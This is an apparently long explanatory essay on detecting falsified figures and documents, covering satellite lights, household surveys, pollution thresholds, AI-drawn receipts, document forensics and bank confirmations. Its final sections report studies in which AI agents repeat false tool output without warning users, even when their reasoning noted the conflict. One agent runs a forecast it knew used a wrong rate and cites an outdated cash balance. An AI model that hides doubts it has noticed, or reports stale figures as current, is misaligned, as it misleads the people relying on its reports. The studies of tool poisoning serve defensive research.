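A city that ranks 60th for light and 40th for GDP scores 20, the difference between the two ranks, which suggests exaggeration. The measure does not assume how much light a given amount of GDP should produce. But a city of banks and software companies would also score high. And if all cities inflated their GDP by 10%, no rank would change, so the measure can only find cities that exaggerate more than the others.

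### Vaccination reports and household surveys

Lights and taxes are indirect evidence of GDP, but a survey can directly measure what an official figure reports. For example, a clinic reports how many children it vaccinated, and interviewers ask parents in a random sample of homes whether their children are vaccinated. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared administrative figures with household surveys in several African countries and found that official statistics systematically exaggerated progress.

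Discrepancies between official figures and independent measurements have been linked to financial incentives. Governments misled donors under a results-based aid programme in which the vaccine alliance Gavi paid them $20 for each additional child reported as vaccinated, so 10,000 children who existed only on paper were worth $200,000. Schools also misled governments. After some countries replaced school fees with a government grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures moved away from survey estimates, because schools now gained from reporting more pupils.

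An honest government can also report a rate that differs from the survey. Officials usually calculate a vaccination rate by dividing the number of doses given by an estimate of the number of children. If nurses vaccinate 900 children in a district that the last census puts at 1,000, the official rate is 90%. If the district has grown to 1,200 children, a perfect survey will find 75%. A change in the gap when payment starts is therefore much better evidence of falsification than the gap itself. A vaccine that the programme does not pay for is a useful comparison, because the same nurses record it for the same children and an outdated census would distort both rates equally.

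Independent surveys can also be wrong. In spring 2021, two large American surveys overestimated how many adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. By the end of May, one with as many as 250,000 responses had put uptake at 70%, while the official count was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The other survey was 14 points too high. A random sample of 250,000 people would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but the respondents were not a random sample, and collecting more unrepresentative answers does not correct the error. An AI adviser that trusted whichever source had more data would have rejected the accurate figure.

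### Readings just below a limit

Sometimes there is no second source, but a rule gives the reporter a reason to prefer some values to others. Until the early 2010s, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index and called any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". To qualify for a national environmental award, a city needed 80% of its days to be blue-sky days, or 85% from 2007. The index also counted in local officials' evaluations. A city therefore benefited from lowering a reading from 103 to 99, but not from 83 to 79.

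The limit of 100 does not affect weather or traffic, so honest readings should spread smoothly across it. If officials lower readings that are slightly too high, there will be too few days just above the limit and too many just below it. The table gives an invented example in which a city has moved ten days from just above the limit to just below it.

| Reported index | 86–90 | 91–95 | 96–100 | 101–105 | 106–110 | 111–115 |
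|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days, honest readings | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Days, after ten moved | 24 | 22 | 30 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

The clustering test uses readings near the limit to estimate the number of days on each side of it, then checks whether the jump is larger than chance would produce. Here, 38 days fall in the two ranges next to the limit. If the readings were not falsified, 30 or more of those days would fall on the lower side less than once in a thousand times.

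Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested daily readings from Chinese cities between 2001 and 2010 for signs of manipulation. About half of the cities had reported suspicious levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. A test at the usual 5% level would flag about one honest city in 20 by chance. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated how many days each of 111 cities had manipulated. Their estimate for Beijing was 4% to 16.8% of each year's reported blue-sky days, or 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 of them.

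A real effort to meet the limit can also produce clustering. A city that forecasts an index of 104 and closes some factories for the day may truly reach 98. But a city can't control its air to within a few points, so a real effort should also produce many days well below 100 and some above it. Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious readings tended to occur on days when manipulation would be hardest to notice. Closing factories works equally well whether or not a false reading is likely to be noticed, so this finding fits falsification much better.

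Thresholds also lead people to keep figures below them in other settings. HealthSouth's staff kept false entries under $5,000 because auditors only checked entries above that amount. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just under the legal limit. Honest people also respond to thresholds, like the employees Harford describes who submitted expense claims for £18 and £19.

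The test detects only readings that were moved a short distance across the limit. If a city lowered all its readings by a tenth, the whole distribution would shift without a jump at the limit, and the change could be detected only with a second monitor.

### Monitors that the reporter can reach

In 2012, China announced a system of automatic pollution monitors that send their readings directly to the central government and the public. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* notes that this made it much harder for local authorities to leave out polluted days or hours. It also links the new system to more earnings manipulation by companies, so making pollution data harder to falsify may have encouraged the falsification of earnings.

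The local authorities still had access to the air monitors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that in October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for tampering with monitors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. The readings then went to Beijing automatically and unaltered, so software that checked only whether anybody had edited them would have found nothing wrong.

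US diplomatic missions in several Chinese cities ran their own air-quality monitors, which local officials could not access. In five cities between January 2015 and June 2017, hourly readings from these monitors and the official ones diverged more often than chance would explain, especially when pollution was high. The official readings tended to be lower in those hours. Monitors in different parts of a city will always disagree somewhat, but location alone would not make the official ones read low mainly when pollution was high.

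### What an AI system can add

Most of the work in these comparisons is finding a second source and matching it to the first. An analyst has to work out whether two spellings refer to the same clinic, convert fiscal years to calendar years and find out whether "vaccinated" means one dose or three. LLM agents are well suited to this because they can read definitions in many languages and search far more sources than a person can. For the clinic with 412 births, an agent could look up the area's population, the clinic's orders of delivery supplies and the number of newborns who later received a first vaccine. It could also repeat the comparison for thousands of clinics and look for gaps that began at the same time as a payment scheme.

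An agent can only compare measurements that somebody has made. If nobody outside the clinic has counted births or visited mothers, the agent cannot find an independent count by reading more documents. It could at most identify which measurement would settle the question and recommend that someone make it.

The agent may also find many sources that agree because they copied one another. Martinez took his GDP figures from the World Bank, but governments still report those figures about themselves. A government's yearbook, the World Bank's database and a news article that cites the database therefore repeat a single measurement. Wedgewood's invented polls spread the same way, from the firm to the aggregators.

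Suppose a false figure has a 10% chance of matching any one independent source by accident. It then has a 0.1% chance of matching three, so agreement between all three is strong evidence that the figure is true. If the three sources copied the figure, they would match it whether or not it was true, so their agreement is not evidence. An agent that only counts matching pages will treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, it has to trace each figure back to the person or instrument that first recorded it, which is difficult when a page does not give its source.

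Some sources are only partly independent of the official figures. In household surveys, interviewers often copy vaccinations from a card that the parent keeps, and the nurse who filled in the card also filled in the clinic's register. The survey will still expose invented children in the register, because no home has a card for them. It is much weaker evidence about whether real children received their recorded doses, because the nurse may have written the same false entry on the card.

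Comparing sources will not expose a falsifier who controls all of them, such as a district office that sets its clinics' figures. A national government may control its statistics office, tax authority and customs service, but it does not control the satellites overhead or its trading partners' import records. Eurostat had no such outside check on Greece's deficit figures. For an important figure, having at least one agreeing source outside the reporter's control therefore matters more than the number of sources that agree.

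## Establishing where a document came from

For most individual payments and loans, nobody has independently measured the underlying fact, so the evidence consists of documents, many of them from the person who wants the money. A lender or an AI adviser can still try to find out who made each document and whether anyone has altered it since.

### Matching the order, the delivery note and the invoice

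Many organisations check suppliers' invoices with a three-way match. The buyer's purchasing department writes an order listing the items, quantities and prices. Warehouse staff count the goods when they arrive and sign the delivery note. The supplier sends the invoice. Software releases the payment only if all three documents agree. Suppose a clinic orders 500 boxes of gloves at $4 each, 450 boxes arrive, and the supplier bills for 500. The invoice is for $2,000 but the clinic owes $1,800, so the software holds the payment.

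Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as a supplier splitting a delivery or adding a freight charge that was not on the order. Buyers therefore usually allow a small tolerance, so a bill inflated by less than that passes.

The match works because the three documents come from people with different interests. A supplier gains from an inflated bill, but the clerk who counts the boxes does not. If one person produces all three, the documents will agree whether or not any gloves exist. An employee could do this with a login that can place orders, confirm deliveries and add suppliers. A company that borrows against its unpaid invoices could do it too, because it gives the lender the invoice, the customer's order and the signed delivery note. The wholesaler could support its fictitious sale with three matching documents in this way. An AI agent that received them in one email would have a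 single source, and would need to ask the customer or the delivery company for a second.

### Receipts drawn by AI

Image generators can now produce a whole receipt, including the creases and the table it is lying on. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts for expense claims, ahead of templates from dubious websites. This ranking can only include fakes that were caught. *Expenses fraud*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes an accountant who had yet to see an AI receipt "that would genuinely fool me", but the accountant would not have noticed one that did.

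In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write receipts for 159 kinds of merchant and an image model turn them into photographs. They mixed the 935 results with 300 genuine receipts and asked five LLMs to judge each one. The best clue was arithmetic, because the image model draws digits as shapes without calculating, so subtotals often did not match the items above them. Human judges were better than the models at spotting visual flaws, but the best models beat them overall because they checked the sums.

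A Claude Sonnet model did best, with an F1 score of 97.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 2.3% of the genuine receipts. Grok 4 caught nearly every fake but flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts. Llama 4 Scout raised the fewest false alarms but missed 89% of the fakes. If one claim in 100 were fake and Gemini caught every fake, only 31% of its flags would be correct. Some of the researchers work for Scam.ai, a detection company, so they benefit if readers take the threat seriously.

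The arithmetic errors come from one method of producing the image. A fake receipt with correct totals would pass this check, and so would a genuine receipt with an altered date.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used newer generators to make 1,200 AI counterparts of 200 genuine photographs. The photographs were of the kind that people submit in small disputes, and 20 showed receipts or lists. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images. They rejected 51% of the genuine receipts and accepted 29% of the fake ones. Their reasons for rejecting genuine receipts included creases, warped edges and uneven print, which are normal on thermal paper. The participants knew that some images were fake, so a busy claims clerk would probably reject fewer.

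The four LLMs in the same test made the opposite mistake. They accepted every genuine photograph but caught only 5.9% of the images from the strongest generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Because the test had only 20 genuine receipts, a model's false positive rate on receipts could still be as high as 17%. Asking several models would not have helped much, because 39% of the fakes got past all four. Only about 10% would have got past four independent judges with the same average recall.

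Other detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in an image. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, had AI models redraw 545 photographed documents, and set each detector to flag 5% of the genuine ones. The best detector caught 59% of the redrawn documents, compared with 73% of redrawn ordinary photographs. Much of a page is blank, and generators leave few traces there. If 5% of documents were fake, about 38% of this detector's flags would be correct.

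On a larger set from 13 generators, the best existing detector was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On documents that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 created from a description, it scored 51%.

The detector did even worse on documents that were created digitally and never photographed. Half of the images were genuine and half were AI-edited versions, and it was right only 36% of the time in the harder of two trials. A detector that accepted every document would score 50%, so a score of 36% means this one flagged at least 28% of the genuine documents. Fu and colleagues trained their own detector on photographed documents, which raised the average across the whole set to 85%, but it scored 50% in this trial. An insurer checking invoices exported from accounting software would accuse honest customers with the first detector and learn almost nothing from the second.

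### Traces of editing

Someone falsifying a genuine document may need to change only a few characters. Examiners use image forensics to look for signs that those characters have a different history from the rest of the page.

*DocQT* (Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) describes the sign that many detectors use, which comes from JPEG compression. JPEG software divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 numbers, and rounds each number to a multiple of a step size from a table.

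Suppose one of these rounding steps is 7 when someone first saves the image and 5 when someone saves it again. The first save leaves only multiples of 7, such as 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28. The second save rounds these to 0, 5, 15, 20 and 30, so 10 and 25 hardly ever occur. If someone pasted in a new figure between the two saves, that part of the image may have missed the first rounding, and its values will include 10 and 25. Software can then mark the patch.

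The gaps depend on the tables, which vary between cameras, scanners and programs. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues found 859 different tables in 13,455 genuine documents that the French insurer MAIF had received. The public collections they examined, which researchers use to train and test detectors, had between one and six. A detector trained on those collections can therefore mark a genuine document as forged because it came from an unfamiliar phone. When the researchers trained one detector on MAIF's tables, it wrongly marked 146 genuine pixels per million, down from 564.

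An insurer would need to know how many genuine documents contain a marked patch, but the rate per pixel does not show this. MAIF receives more than 100,000 claims documents a month, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would create about 1,000 unnecessary reviews a month. The detectors also found almost none of the alterations in a collection of images altered by hand, with an F1 score of 7% at best.

A detector can produce useful scores and still miss a forgery because its threshold is badly chosen. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 published detectors on eight collections without retraining them. The detectors tended to score altered areas higher than genuine ones, but at the standard threshold they marked almost none of the altered areas. They had been trained on photographs with 10% to 30% of the pixels altered, whereas the documents had only 0.3% to 4% altered. Choosing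 a new threshold from ten images of the kind being checked recovered 39% to 55% of the lost performance.

A PDF from a bank contains fonts, layout instructions and details of the program that made it. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a program that compares these features with a profile of genuine documents from the same issuer. At its normal setting, it caught all the simpler forgeries and flagged no genuine documents. Without the profile, it flagged every genuine document at the same setting. One careful forgery matched every feature in the profile and passed. A lender could build profiles for the big banks, but would struggle to build one for every small employer that issues payslips.

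### Comparing a document with others

Contradictions between documents can expose edits that leave no visible trace. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents replaced the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents to create files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the changes, judged 132 of these files and cleared 115.

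In 14 files they raised a concern that matched a real edit, and each time it was a mismatched account or taxpayer number. Their complaints about appearance, such as inconsistent backgrounds, were about features that the genuine documents also had. They noticed 9 of the 23 mismatches that could be seen within a single file, but only 5 of the 78 that required comparing files.

Software could compare every number in every file, and the researchers' own checks found mismatches in 101 of the 132. But the study had no honest applicants, whose files may also contain mismatches if they have several accounts, so the false positive rate of such a comparison is unknown. The editing tool made the mismatches by mistake and Ren and colleagues deliberately left them in, whereas a careful forger would leave fewer.

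*Innovative Image Fraud Detection with Cross-Sample Anomaly Analysis* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossCred, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect real forgeries by comparing documents. Its images, such as payment records and tax invoices, were submitted to the Chinese payments company Ant Group. The paper's own method, CSIAD, retrieves images similar to the one being checked from a database of almost 100,000. An LLM then proposes rules that genuine documents should follow, such as that two payment records with the same account number should have the same account holder. CSIAD drops any rule that past, presumably honest records break, and flags the image if it breaks any remaining rule.

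The test had 109 forged and 109 clean images. The last column uses a base rate of about one anomaly in 1,000, which Wang and colleagues give for real business data.

| Method | F1 | Recall | Clean images flagged, of 109 | Correct flags at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, a visual tampering detector | 45.6% | 43.1% | 50 | 1 in 1,060 |
| TIFDM, another visual detector | 40.6% | 34.9% | 40 | 1 in 1,050 |
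| The system already in use | 41.3% | 28.4% | 10 | 1 in 320 |
| CSIAD | 81.9% | 80.7% | 18 | 1 in 205 |

The two visual detectors did no better than picking images at random. CSIAD did far better, but it would still flag about 200 clean images for each forged one. It also located and correctly explained only 32% of the individual anomalies.

The benchmark probably favours CSIAD, because Wang and colleagues built it by having an LLM search groups of similar images for anomalies. Human reviewers confirmed 558 of the 4,063 cases the LLM found. A forgery that contradicted no other image would rarely have been included. CSIAD is therefore well suited to gangs that reuse one template many times, and much less suited to a single applicant who alters one payslip.

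### Asking the bank directly

An auditor who doubts a bank statement can ask the bank for the balance. Auditors call this external confirmation. It does not depend on how convincing the company's documents look, but the request must reach the real bank and the reply must come back without passing through the company.

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in trustee accounts at two Philippine banks. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve its financial statements after finding that the balance confirmations were false. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forged. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

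The Financial Times reported that month that the money had supposedly been at a Singapore bank in earlier years, and that between 2016 and 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly. A confirmation from a trustee the company chose is only as reliable as the trustee. One of the Philippine banks also suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on a false document, so even a reply from the right bank can be false if an employee there takes part in the fraud.

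The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, has since tightened its rules. Its *AS 2310* (2023) applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which balances to confirm, send the request directly to the bank or customer, and receive the reply directly from them. For cash held by others, the auditor must either confirm the balance this way or look at the bank's own records directly, for example on its secure website.

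The standard lists signs that someone may have intercepted a reply, such as an address different from the one on the request. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor has to ask for it again. Auditors may use an electronic confirmation service unless the company could override the service's controls. The standard also says that a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may be more reliable than one that asks the bank to agree with a figure.

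The rule is weaker for money that customers owe. If experience suggests that customers will not reply, the auditor may instead examine purchase orders and shipping documents that the company received from outsiders. The company supplies these documents, which are among those in a three-way match, so a company that forged them could pass the check.

AI agents could send confirmation requests to banks far more cheaply than auditors can. An agent would have to look up the bank's contact details itself, because a forged statement can include the forger's email address or phone number.

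### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a recipient check a document without contacting the issuer. For a bank statement, it works as follows:

1. The bank creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that document software trusts, checks that the public key belongs to the bank and issues a certificate confirming it.
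3. When the bank issues a statement, its software calculates a hash, a number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
4. The software uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature, and attaches it to the file with the certificate.
5. The recipient's software calculates the hash again from the file it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

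If someone changes the balance in a digitally signed document from 4,000 to 9,000, the hash changes and the signature check fails. As long as the signing method is sound and the private key stays secret, a forger cannot produce a new signature that matches the altered document. The forger could still sign with a different certificate, so the recipient also has to check whose name is on the certificate.

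A failed digital signature check shows that the file has changed, but the cause may be innocent, such as a program that altered the file when someone saved it again. Printing and scanning a statement removes the signature. Many small suppliers never sign their invoices, so a system that treated unsigned documents as suspicious would flag most of them.

Provenance metadata applies the same method to a file's history. Under C2PA Content Credentials, the best-known standard, a participating camera or program attaches a signed record of how it made the file, including a hash of the content. Programs that edit the file later can add signed entries. A claims system could use this record to identify a receipt made by an image generator. Some generators also hide a watermark in the pixels. But Tan and colleagues point out that not every commercial generator adds such marks, that generators people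 run on their own computers don't have to add them, and that watermarks are easy to remove. A receipt without a mark could therefore be either genuine or fake.

A valid signature proves only who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. If an authorised clerk at the clinic enters 412 births instead of 212 and signs the return, the signature will still be valid. The air monitors in Xi'an had a similar weakness after officials blocked their pipes. A signature makes it easier to assign responsibility, though. If a back-check later finds 212 births, the ministry will know that the false figure came from the clinic's account and not from the district office, but not who told the clerk to enter it.

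## Whether AI agents question the records they are given

Somebody has to suspect a false return that a clinic has validly signed before they can catch it. In most of the tests described so far, the researchers raised that suspicion themselves by asking the model whether the accounts contained an error or the receipt was fake. An agent at work may get no such question. If a ministry asked it to divide a budget among 200 clinics, for example, it might have to question the figures without being prompted.

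### Five steps without help

To catch the false return unaided, an agent has to complete five steps:

1. Notice that the figure may be false, for example because 412 births is about twice what the area's population would normally produce.
2. Choose a suitable test. Comparing births with later first vaccinations suits this case, while testing the monthly totals against Benford's law does not.
3. Run the test correctly, usually by writing code that matches the right clinics, months and definitions.
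4. Read the result against the base rate. In the example of the 200 clinics, a flag meant a 30% chance of falsification.
5. Report the doubt to the person who will act on the recommendation.

If an agent completed each of the five steps 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five only 33% of the time. A checklist in the prompt, like the one Panda used, does the first step for the model and much of the second, so results from such prompts can't show how often an agent would start checking on its own.

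### False search results and false calculations

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first and last steps. The researchers gave 14 models false information through three tools, and the basic prompt did not warn the models about it.

The first tool was a web search, which the models used to answer 418 factual questions. Another LLM rewrote the results to support a wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second tool was an LLM assistant that summarised documents, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. The third ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. A program multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

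The table shows how often the models repeated the false content in their final answers. The last column covers six of the models, with and without a prompt instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls.

| Tool | Repeated the false content | Repeated it on questions they got right without the tool | Effect of the instruction to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.4% → 70.0% |
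| LLM assistant | 40.1% | 26.8% | 39.0% → 35.2% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% | 40.2% → 30.4% |

The models varied a lot in how often they repeated false code output. Muse Glimmer repeated 4.9% of the wrong results and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%, although GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using fewer questions. All four repeated the false answer about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Newer versions of GPT and Claude have since come out and may do better.

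Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because trusting a search engine or a calculator over one's own memory is usually sensible. Failing to warn users about conflicts is harder to defend. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user about a conflict. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than the others, the share was 1.5%.

Some models had noticed the problem. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, and it mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which the models went on to repeat a false calculation. In 64% to 73% of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. For two GPT models, the researchers had summaries of the reasoning. These mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of such runs, but a summary may leave out doubts that the full reasoning contained.

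Many agents also made extra tool calls after a false result, especially in the code test. Repeating a calculation could not show whether the result was false, because the program altered every output. A calculation with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, would have revealed the alteration. The equivalent check for a clinic's return is to compare the clinic's other figures with facts that have already been confirmed.

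Models resisted false content better when their training data was likely to cover the subject. They repeated more false claims about papers published after their training than about older ones, and more wrong answers about fast-changing facts than about permanent ones. An LLM's training data presumably doesn't include the number of births a particular rural clinic attended, so the model has less basis for rejecting an invented count than for rejecting the wrong name for a chancellor. These rates may therefore understate how often an agent would accept a falsified record.

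Telling models to compare results with what they already knew cut repetition from 75.4% to 67.6%, a larger drop than the instruction to verify in search produced. But accuracy with honest search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% because the models rejected some true information. Labelling a source as low-reliability cut repetition only to 70.3%.

The way a record reaches the model can matter as much as the instructions. When the researchers put the false calculations in the user's message instead of the tool's output, the rate at which they were repeated fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Moving false search answers in the same way produced no such drop. A ministry that tests a model by pasting returns into a chat window may learn little about how an agent treats the same returns when it fetches them from a database.

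### Altered tools, forged evidence and dishonest customers

An agent can finish its task normally while using false values. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced an agent's tools with altered versions. The altered tools returned false values in 93 of 1,476 calls and affected 15 of the 16 tasks. An automated judge still scored every task as a success, as it did with the original tools. An organisation that monitors only task completion would not notice the false values.

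The remedy in the experiment was to send each tool questions with known answers before trusting it. This cut the false values to 20 of 1,159 calls and the affected tasks to nine, and blocked no honest tool. The questions have to be secret, because the operator of a false tool can prepare correct answers to a fixed set. If the tool answers a share ρ of all possible questions correctly, the chance that m questions picked at random will catch it is

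chance of detection = 1 − ρᵐ

With ρ at 90%, 20 secret questions would catch the tool 88% of the time.

Checking against outside evidence also helped in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), where LLMs investigated cyberattacks using four detection programs. The LLMs' accuracy dropped sharply when one program gave corrupted results. A method that compared the programs' results with evidence the programs could not influence recovered most of the lost accuracy, but any errors in that evidence carried over into its results. The LLMs had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger, stronger models might have lost less accuracy.

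*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence made LLMs more likely to accept false claims, and gives an example in which it changed GPT-5's recommendation. In the Wall Street Journal's vending machine test, forged board minutes also misled an agent that controlled real stock.

There is less evidence about agents that deal directly with a dishonest person. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines customer-service agents that break company rules, including by processing requests based on customers' unverified claims. The booking software in such tests carries out any correctly formatted request, even one that the rules forbid, so neither the agent nor its operator gets an error message. Reddy and colleagues recommend putting fixed checks in front of the software instead of relying on the model's judgement. Their work covers rule-breaking in general,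 so it does not measure how often an agent accepts a lie as true.

A fixed check works when the correct value is already stored in a system that the customer cannot edit, such as the fare type of a ticket. A clinic's birth count has no such record to check it against unless somebody has collected one.

### The finance chief that did not close its books

An agent also has to decide when its information is too old or too incomplete to act on. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* with EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an LLM runs the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million and fails if its cash falls below zero.

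Each month the agent can look up information with up to 20 tool calls and then take one action. It can try to raise money, do nothing or close the books, which means reconciling the company's records into accurate, up-to-date statements. Between closings, its detailed reports grow steadily more out of date. If the agent closes the books, it can't try to raise money that month.

Two experienced finance professionals both kept the company alive to the end, but only 16% of the runs by eleven LLMs did. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months, so neglected bookkeeping may seem to explain the models' failures. Beancount.io, a bookkeeping software vendor, writes in its *Research Logs*, "Skipped ledger reconciliation causes the failures." It also claims on its *Financial Management* page that LLMs skip reconciliation 80% of the time.

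Han and colleagues do not make that claim. They say that closing the books regularly kept the professionals informed, but they report that most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy worsened and most models had little cash in reserve. The 80% figure also appears to be based on an average book-closing rate of 19.3%, which includes the human professionals. The models alone closed the books in about 12.5% of months.

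| Agent | Months in which it closed the books | Runs that survived 132 months |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 94.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 20% |

The correlation between closing the books and surviving is about 0.5 across all eleven models, but about 0.1 without Qwen3.5-9B. Stale records may well have contributed to some failures, but about five runs per model are too few to separate their effect from that of a thin cash reserve. Han and colleagues could test this by closing the books automatically every month and seeing whether more companies survive.

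At the start of one run, GPT-5.4 noticed that the forecasting tool assumed an interest rate of 6%, while the market data it had just looked up showed rates of 0.55% and 1.5%. It ran the forecast with the 6% rate anyway. Cash grew for two years and then started to fall. In month 27, GPT-5.4 took no action and looked nothing up, citing the previous month's balance of $37.4 million although the balance had fallen to $34.4 million. GPT-5.4 ran out of cash in all of its runs.

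No one in the EnterpriseArena simulation lies, and closing the books always produces true figures, so it tests how well an agent keeps its information current but not whether the agent would catch a falsified ledger. An agent that relies on last month's balance when it could get the current one with a single call is unlikely to ask a bank to confirm the balance.

### Tools that check an agent's answer against a filing

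New verification tools catch many of the mistakes that agents make with company accounts. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's numerical answer before anyone uses it. An LLM first extracts the figures, periods and units behind the answer. Fixed rules then test whether the information was public at the time, the figures appear in the cited source and are comparable, the arithmetic is right, and the formula fits the question. The program accepts or rejects the answer, or abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

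FinVerify and an LLM judge checked 357 multi-step financial analyses, 190 of which were wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. FinVerify also rejected 65 correct answers, compared with 12 for the judge, and abstained on 67 of the 357. FinVerify did best on questions about subtotals in company filings, where it could recalculate each answer from data the company had submitted to the SEC. On those questions, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions.

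In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) look for a mistake they call "right number, wrong account". For example, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares of a games company. That number was in the filing, but it was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. NumTrace checks that each number matches the source, that it refers to what the agent says it does, and that the source is a primary filing that no later one has replaced.

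Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash copied numbers correctly in at least 92% of cases for every type of filing, but on questions about a group's combined holdings, fewer than half of their numbers referred to the right thing. These mistakes would also cause false alarms in a search for falsification, because an agent that compared the group's total with a figure for something else could find a large discrepancy even though neither figure was falsified.

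Both tools treat the filing as correct. Suppose the wholesaler with the fictitious sale had filed accounts with the SEC showing revenue of 320, when its real revenue was 300. FinVerify would accept an agent's answer of 320, because it matches the filing, and reject the true figure of 300. NumTrace's source check would also pass, because the filing is a genuine primary document. Both tools are useful for catching an agent's own errors, but they don't detect false figures that the agent quotes correctly from a filing.

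### GPT-5.5's two flag rates

GPT-5.5 flagged every clean statement in Panda's test but only 4.1% of the misleading passages in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two tests measure different things, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged, and neither shows that the model is generally too suspicious or too trusting.

| | Panda | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-5.5 read | Three financial statements | One passage from a company's report |
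| What the prompt asked | Work through a list of accounting relations and report any error | Judge whether the passage is misleading or fraudulent |
| Where the evidence was | In the altered figure | Usually outside the passage |
| False records flagged | 62 of 62 | 12 of 294 |
| Clean records flagged | 43 of 43 | The test had none |

Recall minus the false positive rate measures how well flags separate false records from clean ones. It is zero for a model that flags at random and 100 points for a perfect one. GPT-5.5 scored zero on Panda's statements because its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. On the passages, its recall was 4.1% and its false positive rate is unknown, so it scored at most 4.1 points. Its score would be zero if it also called 4.1% of honest passages misleading.

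The two results could therefore come from a model that could not tell false records from clean ones in either test, but flagged records more or less readily depending on the prompt and the material. They could also come from a model that can tell them apart, but whose ability neither test could detect. When asked to list conflicting passages in long financial documents, GPT-5.5 did find 76% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted. The average of 100% and 4.1% is 52%, which does not describe the model's behaviour in either test.

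FinVerify's LLM judge shows the same problem more clearly, because one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged correct and wrong answers in several sets. On the multi-step analyses, it rejected 7% of the correct answers and accepted 63% of the wrong ones. On the subtotals from company filings, it rejected about half of the correct answers. The same model accepted too much in one set and rejected too much in the other, and the prompt and the evidence differed between them. A flag rate is therefore useful only when reported with the records and prompt used and the false positive rate.

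### What a sound test would need

A full test of whether an agent questions its records would give it an ordinary task, such as deciding which of many small companies should get a loan, and record whether it discovers on its own that some of the accounts are falsified.

Each falsified file should have a clean version for the same company, so that the agent cannot use size or industry to identify the falsified one. The agent should see the two versions in separate runs, because comparing them would reveal the change. The clean files should include innocent irregularities such as late customer payments and typing errors. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, which pairs harmless tools with malicious ones that look the same from outside. Its score penalises missed attacks and also counts whether the agent can still use the harmless tools.

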